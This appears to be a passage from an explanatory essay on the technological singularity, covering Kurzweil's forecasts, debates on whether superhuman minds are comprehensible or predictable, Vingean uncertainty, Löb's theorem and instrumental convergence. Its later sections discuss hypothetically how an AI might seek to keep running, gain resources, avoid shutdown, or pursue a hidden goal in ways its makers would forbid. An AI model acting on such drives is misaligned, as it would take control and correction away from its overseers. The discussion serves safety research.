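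*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that Kurzweil scored his own predictions as 86% accurate in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. The failures matter more than the average here because several concern biology and nanotechnology, and a merger between brains and computers depends on these fields as well as on computing. In the questions and answers, Kurzweil expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s and make it possible to overcome most major diseases, which medicine still cannot do. He also expected cheap tabletop devices in the 2020s that could make almost any product from raw materials. Nobody has such a device, with three years of the decade left.

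### What the 2024 book kept and changed

Kurzweil kept both dates in 2024, but the book uses the word "singularity" for something slightly different.

| | 2005 book, with its questions and answers | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| What the word names | A period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow | The expansion of human minds by merging with AI |
| Turing test | By the end of the 2020s | 2029 |
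| Singularity | 2045 | Around 2045 |
| Size of the change | Machine intelligence made in that year is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 | People extend their minds many millions-fold |
| Route to the merger | Billions of tiny robots in the capillaries of the brain | A link from the upper layers of the neocortex to artificial neurons in the cloud, in the 2030s |
| Doubling time of computing per dollar | About a year | About sixteen months |

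Kurzweil has in effect kept the same date for a different event, and the smaller number makes that date easier to defend. He expects the artificial part of a connected mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the link exists. A further thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or about 13 years at the newer pace, so a link in the early 2030s would raise that multiple to millions by about 2045.

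Kurzweil also now calls "singularity" a metaphor. He writes that it conveys "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" at today's level of intelligence, but that we "will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". In 2005 he already held that the break would exist only for unenhanced people. In 2024 he promises that people will adapt in time, which makes his position depend on engineering schedules. If AI arrives on time and the brain-computer link comes ten years late, computing per dollar will have doubled another seven and a half times, a factor of about 180, while everyone is still unenhanced. All of humanity would then experience the break, even though in principle it depends on who is looking.

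Kurzweil does not expect everyone to merge with machines. The 2005 chapter ends with an invented conversation in which Molly, a woman from 2004, worries that the machines will keep her happy but uninformed. George, a machine intelligence from 2048, assures her that she can understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to become enhanced. If she declines, he will still be devoted to her. Molly concludes that she would be a pet. People who decline enhancement might live comfortably but never be able to understand the machines.

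### Can thought reach past the horizon?

Kurzweil sometimes sounds as pessimistic about foresight as Vinge. In an interview with Science Focus, for *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he says that the singularity exceeds our understanding so much "that we can't even imagine what will happen". He gives his considered answer in the *Epilogue* to his 2005 book, where he asks how brains that perform between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ calculations per second could imagine what a civilisation that performs 10⁶⁰ would think and do in 2099. He replies that nobody has ever been inside a black hole, but physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes by thinking about them. He believes that we can also gain "meaningful insights" into what lies past the singularity by thinking about it.

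He adds that black holes are not perfectly sealed. Pairs of particles form near the horizon, one falls in and the other escapes, and the resulting glow, called Hawking radiation, may carry coded information about what happened inside. He doesn't say what would correspond to this glow in the AI singularity.

The black hole comparison shows that a horizon doesn't make all knowledge impossible, but it gives less support to detailed forecasts. Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have equations, tested elsewhere, that still work at the horizon. Nobody has comparable equations for minds or societies. Kurzweil's own conclusions are suitably general, for example that most intelligence will be nonbiological and that civilisation will still count as human. The second is partly a decision about how to use the word "human", so a critic could accept all his facts and still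 reject it. By 2024 he was more cautious, writing that "we cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity".

### A horizon that keeps moving

If only people who fall behind see a break, perhaps those who keep up will never reach it. Michael Lorrey argued this in a September 1998 post to the Extropians email list, which Finney and colleagues preserve. The singularity, he wrote, "is ALWAYS in the future. It will NEVER be reached." He thought of it as the limit of how far a person can see into the future. Approaching it would amplify people's intelligence, so they would see further and the limit would recede. They would always consider themselves human and think of the superhuman as the next improvement.

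Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators Hanson had invited to discuss Vinge's idea, had already proposed the name "concept horizon", which he preferred because a horizon implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that always eludes you. For most people, he said, the point had already arrived, since they had no working model of what was changing their society. In the same email debate, Damien Sullivan also placed the singularity in the past. He argued that language, money, writing and law had long ago let people form companies that make things no single person can understand, and he had heard that no one fully understood a Boeing 747. He also noted that the answer might depend on what the observer measures. If human selves dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities, a novelist would have no story left to tell, but an economist might record a modest rise in national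 income.

A moving horizon does describe part of how people experience technical change. But the retreat in Lorrey's argument requires people's understanding to grow at least as fast as the things they have to understand, and he gives no reason why it should. If it grows more slowly, the horizon comes closer every year, even though people are getting smarter.

"Never reached" also follows partly from his choice of words. If "superhuman" always means "better than whoever is speaking", then no one can ever be superhuman. Vinge used a fixed standard, the human minds of his own time. A machine or an enhanced person could pass it on a particular day, whatever they thought of themselves afterwards.

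Lorrey's evidence also shows a lack of training rather than an inability to learn. He claimed that the internet was already "superhumanly incomprehensible" to some people, including "the average tribal bushman". But such a person lacks only schooling and access, which can be supplied, and the children of any society can grow up to be programmers. Someone without training is like Mark Twain in Vinge's comparison, astonished but able to catch up. To show that incomprehensibility is relative in the stronger sense, Lorrey would need an observer whose mind could not acquire the ideas at all.

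### The embryo and the child

Vinge replied on 19 September 1998 and granted the main point, that participants who enhanced themselves "might take it in stride". He kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. "Horizon" reminded him of past technical changes, which ordinary human minds had been flexible enough to absorb, and he expected this one to be different in kind. "Horizon" also assumes that the person who crosses it is the same person who set out, which he doubted would be true if the change were large or fast enough.

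His example was an embryo of four cells growing into a child. Nobody would say the embryo approached its horizon and found what lay there familiar, though one could argue that it was simply enhanced, since the child includes everything it was. His other example, the distributed computer systems of the time, relates to his earlier worry about selves that split and merge. If some of the processes in such a system had human-level minds, it would be hard to describe the result as "us" moving on to better things.

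The embryo is a poor match in one respect, because unlike an adult who merged with a machine, it has no memories, plans or point of view to lose. If the enhanced person remembered their earlier life, kept the promises they had made in it and could explain why each step had seemed sensible, most people would probably say that the original person had survived the change. Growing up already works roughly like this, and few adults think that the child they were died in the process.

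In *celebrating*, a page for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, Kurzweil explains what a person is by comparing himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes constantly, but the pattern stays. He notes that a sufficiently exact copy of his body and brain would share the pattern too, so it seems that being the same person takes more than sharing a pattern. The merger with AI raises the opposite difficulty, since a mind that has grown a millionfold keeps the old pattern only as a tiny part, much as the child includes the embryo.

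Changing something familiar beyond recognition, even by improving it, looks much like destroying it, and Chislenko called this "death forward". He recommended that people give up the idea of a fixed self and think of themselves as processes. This deals with the fear of such change, and it may be the most accurate way to describe an ordinary human life. But it also concedes much of Vinge's case. A process can continue from a person today to a mind that shares almost none of that person's concerns, and then "people adapted" would mean only that something had descended from them.

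Whether Vinge's doubt applies therefore depends on the size of the steps and the time between them. On Kurzweil's 2024 schedule, the link would give a person, all at once or nearly so, an artificial part with thousands of times the capacity of the biological brain, before slower growth towards the millions began. If people could add capacity a little at a time, with years to get used to each addition, the horizon would be the better image for those who crossed it. Those who did not cross would still face whatever the others had become.

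## Does the idea of an incomprehensible event make sense?

Machines could be "unknowable" in several ways to people who decline to merge with them. These people might fail to foresee what the machines did, or fail to follow an explanation afterwards. The machines' findings might be impossible to state in any human language. Or people might describe the machines correctly and still not know what it was like to be one. An event can therefore be incomprehensible to particular people in particular respects. It is much harder to defend the idea of an event about which nobody can know anything, because the people who believe in such an event nearly always go on to describe it.

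### Four ways of not knowing

| Failure | What it means | A case | What people still know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | No forecast made beforehand beats guessing | The next number on a fair roulette wheel | The odds, and how the wheel works |
| Incomprehensible | People could not understand it even afterwards, with explanation and time | A forced checkmate, for a child who can never follow the explanation | That the checkmate exists |
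| Indescribable | No sentence in any human language states it | The thoughts of an alien whose language nobody could ever translate | Perhaps only that the alien makes noises |
| Known as fact but not as experience | People can describe it correctly but cannot know what it is like | A bat's sonar | How the sonar works, and what the bat uses it for |

Any of these failures can occur without the others. Roulette, like Maxwell's rock, is unpredictable but easy to understand afterwards. Prediction can also succeed without understanding. In a 1998 email debate with colleagues, Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly has no understanding of people but keeps away from large animals, some of which would like to catch it. Lice and cockroaches live off human beings successfully with an equally crude model of them. A cockroach that runs from a footstep knows nothing about insecticide, but its model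 still works better than guessing.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known account of facts that outsiders can know but not experience. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel argued that nothing suggests this feels like any human sense, and that a person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic learns only how it would feel for a person to behave like a bat. He thought a proper idea of the bat's experience would require taking up the bat's point of view. He allowed that this might be partly possible, because some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane and may have a rough idea of what sonar is like.

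Anyone can still study the bat's physics and biology. Nagel makes the same point about a Martian scientist who cannot see but could still understand lightning as a physical event. In 1998, Bostrom applied this distinction to superhuman minds. If they filled the universe with extremely blissful experiences, nobody today could imagine how those would feel, and Bostrom granted that in this sense posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But he saw no reason this should stop ordinary humans from predicting much of what posthumans would do, or even how they would think.

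### Incomprehensible to whom, and in what respect?

Some people will always be better placed than others to understand a change. Adrian Tymes had written that most of his friends no longer tried to predict their own lives, or the technology they would have, even a year or two ahead. Sandberg (2000) replied in *Re: Incomplete Singularity* that he thought the singularity would make things unknowable only "for people standing too far away from it". Like Lorrey, he expected the horizon to keep receding, but added that people close to it could see only a short time ahead.

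Tymes also asked how people who choose not to become posthuman could have accurate information about a life they cannot comprehend. Sandberg answered that ignorance has several levels. Some people have their facts wrong, and others have had no chance to ask questions. It is harder to help people whose preconceptions lead them to fit all new information into familiar patterns, and hardest to help those who choose which sources to look at based on their values. But better information, conversation or a change of heart could in principle overcome each of these obstacles. An event would be fully incomprehensible only if none of these helped.

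People might also understand some aspects of a superhuman mind, such as its aims, its products or their effects on the world, but not others, such as how it thinks. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn all matter into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. A child could grasp its aim and recognise its products, even if no human expert could follow its engineering or planning. The resulting world would be appalling but easy to understand.

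A superintelligence that aimed to create as much pleasure as possible would be harder to predict, although its aim is just as simple. Nobody knows what arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure, so people could know its aim exactly and still not know what the world would look like once it had finished. When someone calls superintelligence incomprehensible, it therefore matters whether they mean its thoughts, its aims or its feelings, because an argument about one need not apply to the others.

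### The claim that defeats itself

The strongest version of the idea is that nobody can know anything about what follows the singularity. A weak objection is that this claim is itself knowledge about what follows. Someone making the claim can simply add "except this".

The serious problem arises when someone who calls the future unknowable gives reasons to care about it. Anyone who expects that future to be vast, wonderful or deadly claims to know something important about it. In his 1996 essay, Vinge wrote that the world after the singularity is in a sense beyond human knowing, "since the major players will be as gods compared to us". His reason is a forecast that there will be players, that some will matter more than others, and that the major ones will be immensely more powerful than people.

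Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the singularity, went further in Hanson's 1998 symposium. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet he also wrote that human civilisation would not survive, and that the singularity's probable moral value vastly outweighed humanity's own. He reasoned that beings of superhuman intelligence would be better at discovering what is good and more inclined to act on it. Bostrom, in the same symposium, called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being must adopt worthy goals. At least one of them was wrong, which would be impossible if there were nothing to know about superhuman minds.

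Transpolitica argues that people can reasonably be alarmed about superintelligence without knowing what it will bring. They can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas that nobody can conceive of now, it says, even though they can't say what those ideas will be. It compares this to a nuclear bomb whose trigger depends on radioactive decay. People wouldn't feel relaxed about the bomb just because they couldn't predict when it would go off.

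This is a good defence of partial ignorance, but everyone in the example knows what a nuclear bomb does and is uncertain only about when it will go off. Even the timing is partly known. If the trigger waits for a single atom with a half-life of one day, the chance that the bomb is still intact after t days is (½)^t, or 1 in 128 after a week. Someone who knew nothing about the device would have no more reason to run away from it than towards it.

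### What total ignorance would do to choices

Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot learn what the world will be like after the singularity, not just that they know little about it now. He argued that anyone who accepted this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

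The usual way of valuing an action shows why. One multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

value of action a = Σ P(outcome | a) × worth(outcome)

Suppose that a good future is worth 100 and a bad one 0, and that a laboratory can add safety checks before it switches on its machine. If the checks raise the chance of a good future from 50% to 60%, they are worth 10. But if nobody can know anything about what follows, the laboratory has to use the same probabilities with or without the checks. The checks are then worth nothing, so the laboratory should skip them if they take any time or money.

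A person could still have a reason not to gamble at all, for example if they rate the present at 60 and the gamble's average value at 50. But someone who knew nothing about the possible outcomes would have no basis for those figures, so even this cautious choice relies on some opinion about what might happen.

Bostrom's argument shows what a person who believed in total unpredictability would have to give up, and hardly anyone who writes about the singularity has given it up. This doesn't prove that the future is predictable, because an unwelcome conclusion may still be true.

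### How little a prediction has to do

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another commentator in the symposium, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He pointed out that people can make predictions without being certain, as long as they treat some possible futures as more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. Nielsen found it ridiculous to claim that no useful predictions of this kind would be possible after AI had become dominant, though he expected them to be much less reliable.

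Information theory offers a way to measure this. The uncertainty in a set of probabilities, in bits, is

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Take four possible futures. A forecaster who thinks them equally likely has an uncertainty of 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits, the amount that two yes-or-no questions would settle. A forecaster who gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has

(0.7 × 0.51) + 3 × (0.1 × 3.32) ≈ 1.36 bits

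If these probabilities are well founded, the forecaster has removed about a third of the uncertainty and still expects to be wrong three times in ten. Ruling out a future also reduces uncertainty. If a law of nature excludes one of four equally likely futures, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.58, although the forecaster has no idea which of the other three will happen.

The probabilities must be well founded, because anyone can write down 0.7. One way to check them is to give the forecaster a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurs. Suppose a forecaster assigns 0.7 to one of four outcomes and 0.1 to each of the others. Their average penalty is 1.36 bits if those odds are right, but 2.62 bits if the outcomes are equally likely, which is worse than the 2 bits they would get by assigning 0.25 to each. A weather forecaster can build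 up a record on this test, but nobody can do so for a singularity that happens once.

Nielsen's standard is also very easy to meet. Assigning probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 to four outcomes gives an uncertainty of about 1.997 bits, just below the maximum of 2. That is enough to refute total unpredictability, but the forecast is almost useless. A defender of Vinge could make the weaker claim that people will know almost nothing. That claim is coherent, but it is a matter of degree, and the defender would have to argue for it question by question.

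The retreat is sensible for another reason. Total ignorance does not determine a set of probabilities, because giving every outcome an equal probability produces different results depending on how the outcomes are listed. If the list is "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out", each gets one half. If someone divides survival into three kinds, extinction drops to one quarter, though nobody has learned anything. Choosing a list already requires some view about which differences matter.

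Nielsen, however, used "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" to mean the claim that people could make no predictions beyond the arrival of dominant AI, so his objection does not address Vinge's comparison with the goldfish, which concerns understanding. He recognized the difference, remarking that understanding something does not imply being able to predict it. For example, social scientists may be able to explain a revolution after it has happened even though they could not predict it.

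### "We cannot predict anything"

Sandberg objected to the phrase because of its effect on discussion. In his contribution to the symposium, the writer Damien Broderick quoted Sandberg's warning about the idea that people will turn into something completely different and unknowable. Sandberg thought this was the most dangerous of the versions of the singularity he distinguished, because it is so overwhelming. Many discussions of it ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, which he compared to believers ending a discussion with the will of God. He also thought it encouraged people to feel helpless.

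Hanson repeated the comparison. He complained that many of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked people for even attempting an analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers. Vinge did not quite do so, but he replied that he liked such speculation himself.

The warning is about a habit of argument, and a bad habit can form around a true statement. Still, it identifies something odd about the claim that "we cannot predict anything." When physicists find that a system is chaotic, they also calculate how far ahead they can forecast it. People who say we cannot predict anything usually offer no such calculation, and people who accept the claim have no reason to look for one. In his reply to Tymes, Sandberg said that people who stop trying to predict their own lives give up their rationality. He agreed that the future is highly unpredictable, but thought this made planning more necessary.

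He has since used the black hole to describe a loss of control. In the blog post *A somewhat delayed annual review*, he writes that he thinks "we passed the event horizon in 2025". Once a traveller crosses a black hole's event horizon, every path leads to the singularity. He means that the pull to build and use AI is growing, and that the forces that might have regulated it rationally are weak. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a milder comparison with the innermost stable orbit around a black hole, inside which a spacecraft falls in unless it fires its engines.

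Bostrom argued that people who can foresee nothing cannot steer. Sandberg's metaphor describes people who can see quite well where they are going but cannot turn back. These problems need different remedies, because more research may improve a forecast but will not by itself give anyone the power to act on it.

### Thoughts that nobody could translate

The failure might go deeper than forecasting. Perhaps a superhuman mind would think in concepts so foreign that people could not translate any of its thoughts. An argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson implies that this makes no sense. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, was concerned with human languages and scientific theories. Some philosophers and linguists held that different peoples, or scientists before and after a revolution, organise the world with concepts that do not translate into one another. Davidson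 replied in steps:

1. People who speak different languages share a set of concepts if they can translate what the others say. A completely alien set of concepts would therefore need a language of which we could translate no significant part.
2. Something other than translation would then have to show that it was a language at all. The usual answer is that it organises reality or experience, or fits it.
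3. Organising applies to things with parts. One can arrange the shirts and shoes in a closet, but not the closet itself. A language that sorted shirts and shoes would already be very like ours.
4. For a theory to fit all possible evidence is simply for it to be true. So the alien language would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
5. We have no grasp of truth in a foreign language apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", and the second half of that statement is a translation.

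Davidson concluded that nothing could lead us to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own. We can, however, recognize smaller differences. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch and admires the "yawl", the best guess is that the friend uses the word differently. We can make that guess only because we assume that the friend agrees with us about nearly everything else in view.

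Davidson also imagined that people could translate Saturnian into English, and that Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but that nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. We would start to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. His doubt seems weaker if people one day hear about a superhuman mind through a similar chain of lesser machines. If an interpreter had proved reliable on everything people could check, and its reports from further up the chain led to medicines that worked, people would have some reason to believe those reports meant something.

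Davidson's argument seriously weakens the idea of a superhuman mind that is wholly alien and yet recognisably a mind. If people could translate nothing it said, they would have no grounds for thinking it had beliefs or plans. Vinge partly conceded this in 1998 when he allowed that people might take such a creation for another force of nature. But Davidson infers what makes sense from what people could recognise, and a critic may reject that inference. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004), a reply in the journal *Ratio*, grants for the sake of argument that there are no untranslatable languages, but uses Davidson's own work to build counterexamples to his claim that there are therefore no alternative sets of concepts. It argues that his reasoning relies on an equivocation.

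### Truths beyond human reach

Nagel argued that our inability to conceive of something does not show that it doesn't exist. In his 1974 paper, he asked the reader to imagine intelligent bats or Martians trying to work out what it is like to be human. The structure of their minds might make them fail, but we know they would be wrong to conclude that human experience has no precise character. We would make the same mistake if we denied that their experience has a precise character because we cannot conceive of it.

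Nagel returned to the subject in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, where he opposed the view, which he attributed to Davidson, that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. According to Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel's main evidence is a comparison. People who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old cannot grasp some truths that other adults can. There could be beings as far above those other adults, and they might grasp truths that those adults never could.

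Nagel never defines "we". Edward takes him to mean people whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own, which is close to what others call an unaided human. If an enhancement let someone conceive the missing truth, that person would no longer be one of "us". So "we could never conceive it" would remain true even if everyone alive had been enhanced and understood it.

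Edward thinks the comparison is not enough to answer Davidson. It explains why it is natural to believe in inconceivable truths, but Davidson knew he was departing from a natural belief and gave a reason, drawn from Tarski, which Nagel does not discuss. Edward compares this to answering a determinist by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will. In a second paper, *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, Edward also rejects Nagel's charge that the opposing view makes the world depend on minds. People can conceive of mountains and rivers, and someone who holds the view can accept that these things existed before there were any minds.

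Edward then offers an example that supports Nagel's conclusion better than the comparison does. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The child asks why, and the players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves. They go through it in words and then on the board, but the child cannot follow. They try other positions and find that the child understands forced mates only in simple cases and will never understand the harder ones. Yet the child already has every concept the explanation uses, such as kings and moves.

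A person can therefore be unable to understand a sentence in their own language. Every truth that a superhuman mind discovers might be expressible in English, as Davidson's argument requires, and some of those sentences might still be too difficult for any unaided human to understand. Edward concludes that Davidson can accept that there are inconceivable truths. An event could likewise be describable but incomprehensible, so someone who believes in incomprehensible events doesn't have to claim that they are indescribable.

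The example assumes its conclusion, because Edward stipulates that the child will never understand. Real players would know only that the child had failed so far, and the child might see the mate at once a few years later. Similarly, people who faced a superhuman discovery could not rule out that the next explanation would succeed, however many had failed.

People can know that there are truths nobody can know, even though they can't say what those truths are. A reviewer in Inference expresses a more general doubt about this as an exchange in which a sceptic asks a realist for an example and the realist has to admit that none is possible. But either an odd or an even number of leaves fell in some forest a thousand years ago, and no one will ever find out which. Nagel's example is that infinite numbers of different sizes would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before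 the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them.

The child is in a similar position and has better evidence. The players are usually right about chess, and the child can test them by taking over the losing side, which will be checkmated within four moves whatever the child tries. After a few attempts the child knows that the forced mate exists and that the players can see why, even though the child cannot. People could have the same kind of evidence about a superhuman mind if its plans kept succeeding and they kept failing to understand its patient explanations. The child could not learn from the games how much more the players could see.

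## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than the forecaster?

A child who cannot follow a forced checkmate can still predict, after losing a few games, who will win the next one. As a mind becomes smarter than the forecaster, its individual actions become harder to predict, but the result becomes easier to predict if the forecaster knows the mind's goal. Some AI safety researchers call this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge.

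Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the idea in a 2008 blog post, *Expected Creative Surprises*. Vinge had run into the problem earlier, when he tried to write something like a story about the first person with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the idea, quotes his account of how the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". Campbell's objection applies more to the character's ideas than to the plot, since a writer who cannot invent a superhuman plan can still describe a rival losing to it.

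### Unknown moves, known winner

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew it would play to win but could not foresee all its moves, because they were weaker players than it was. Anyone who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that people can't accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof shows only that no one can foresee every decision unaided. People could still foresee many of them, and the programmers of a deterministic machine can find out its next move by running a second copy. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can still beat random guessing.

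Chess ratings put numbers on the contrast. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts the stronger player's expected score from the rating gap D alone, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 800 points, the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, without using any information about openings or moves. If no games are drawn, a forecaster's uncertainty about the winner is about 0.08 bits. If the forecaster thinks the stronger player is equally likely to choose any of 20 legal moves, the uncertainty about that single turn is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

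The formula also covers players who have never met. A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. If Anna is rated 400 points above Ben, and Ben 400 above Clara, the odds multiply to 100 to 1 for Anna against Clara, matching the 800-point result. But a rating summarises past games, so a new machine has no rating until it has played somebody, and a chess rating does not predict how well the machine would run a company.

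A chess player who moves at random is hard to predict but loses, so unpredictability alone is not a sign of strength. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random using the probabilities you would have given Deep Blue's possible moves. Suppose each position offers two plausible moves, one winning and one losing, and you cannot tell which is which, so you give each a probability of 50%. That forecast is equally good for both machines. But Deep Blue plays the winning move every time, while RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten such positions without a mistake. A move you thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, its search has probably found something you missed.

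Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*, a post on the site Read the Sequences. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will reach the airport, even if you don't know where in the city you started. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the roads.

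### Trusting a successor

A machine that designs a better machine also faces the forecaster's problem, because it must decide whether to approve its successor without knowing what the successor will do. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself, even if they are far more intelligent.

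Standard decision theory is little help, because it assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), such an agent could not know that its future self will act rationally without also knowing exactly what that self will do. A more realistic agent has to reason about all its successor's actions at once, without listing them. It might try to prove that "whatever my successor does, it will first have proved that the action is safe".

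A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits how far an agent can trust a successor that reasons in the same formal system. A consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. So the agent cannot establish that everything its successor proves will be true, and if it adds that trust to its assumptions, it becomes inconsistent. By 2019, the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above a fixed threshold. Nobody had a general mathematical account of when a mind is justified in this kind of trust, which is roughly how people trust surgeons and pilots.

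### Limits that apply to every mind

Physics lets us predict some things about a superintelligence without knowing its goals. Nothing travels faster than light, so one switched on in 2050 cannot affect anything more than 100 light-years away before 2150. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom made the bolder forecast that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation, spreading at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the front would be 50 light-years from its origin after a century.

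Physics also limits what a superintelligence could predict. In AI Impacts' example of a pinball bouncing between disks, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to the width of a disk. No mind, however intelligent, can forecast the ball beyond that point. But a mind that can nudge the ball after every bounce can steer it to a particular place with little forecasting.

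Computer science sets similar limits. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether the program will do some particular thing, such as produce a given output. This limit applies to superhuman programmers and to people who want to check an AI before running it, although it doesn't rule out checking particular programs. A process may still be predictable in outline even if nobody can work out its details in advance. Yampolskiy quotes Israeli and Goldenfeld, who showed this for some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules.

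These limits rule out very few of the outcomes people care about, since both paradise and human extinction are compatible with them. A forecaster may also have misjudged the limits, as someone in the tenth century would have been wrong about many things people could do by the twentieth.

### Means that suit almost any end

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that very different AI systems would develop some of the same drives. Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". Whether an AI aims to cure a disease, win at chess or make park benches, it will probably do better if it keeps running, keeps its aim and has more resources. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) derives one of these drives. An agent with limited computing power has to approximate, and if it models how those approximations affect its results, it will choose actions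 that give it more computing power.

People can also reason backwards from a machine to its maker. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a hypothetical in which people find a giant alien device with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that the cables carry power efficiently and that somebody intelligent designed the device, without knowing what it was for.

Instrumental convergence is a tendency, and its strength depends on the task. An AI that has to add a column of figures and then stop gains nothing from a second data centre. Acquiring resources also takes effort, and an AI might judge that seizing them would provoke people into shutting it down. The argument doesn't predict which resources an AI would seek, or when. The tendency can even make an AI harder to predict. Hibbard, for example, gives the agent an option to act at random, because an agent others can predict may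 be easier to exploit.

### Selection, and what insects get right

Hanson reasoned from selection that if many kinds of mind compete, those better at getting resources and copying themselves will become common, whatever they think about. A forecaster who cannot follow their thoughts can still expect most of them to be good at surviving. Bostrom agreed that economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable, but suspected that there might not be several of them. A single system without rivals could be wasteful or eccentric without being outcompeted. Selection also can't be used to predict traits that don't affect success, which might include whether the winners care about people.

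Hal Finney thought Hanson's conclusions might be equivalent to what insects know about people. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, he proposed judging an insect's model of humans only in the terms the model contains. By that standard, a butterfly that avoids people does reasonably well. People might likewise correctly predict some parts of superhuman behaviour, at the level of detail their own concepts can capture, and miss everything else.

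Natural selection tuned butterflies' reactions over millions of years of encounters with large animals. People would lack that preparation, because nobody has encountered a superhuman mind. Insects' instincts can also fail to prepare them for new threats. The Rocky Mountain locust, which once formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded, could flee birds but had no instinct that prepared it for farming. It was extinct by the early twentieth century, probably because settlers ploughed up the valleys where it laid its eggs.

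### Predicting from values

In 1998, Bostrom proposed a way to make far more detailed predictions. He argued that people will create or become the first superintelligences, so they can influence what those minds value. With advanced technology, such a mind could make the world conform to its values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value would define an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because he expected events that started on a track toward an attractor to continue to its end.

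If a forecaster can narrow a superintelligence's possible values to three, three kinds of future remain. But the forecaster may know the value and still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would contain the most of it, as Bostrom acknowledged with the example of pleasure. Several superintelligences with different values might also compromise on a future that is not among the three.

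The most serious weakness is the premise that a machine will share its makers' values. Bostrom allowed that someone might make a serious mistake, but treated this as the exception. Developers choose a neural network's training examples and rewards, then have to test it to find out what aims it has acquired. If they are wrong about those aims, the list of tracks is no help.

An unknown goal undermines the airport forecast in the same way. If the driver secretly wants to take you somewhere else, you will be just as confident of reaching the airport, and the first few turns may be the same as on the way there. Greater skill then makes the forecast worse, because a more capable driver is more likely to reach the other destination. The chess formula avoids this problem only because the rules of chess define winning.

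The rules also limit what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine all the strategies of a strong chess program, but can be sure that it won't knock over the board. Outside games, nobody has a complete list of the available moves. Even if people know a superintelligence's goal, it might reach that goal in a way they would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

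### Are forecasts of AI collapsing?

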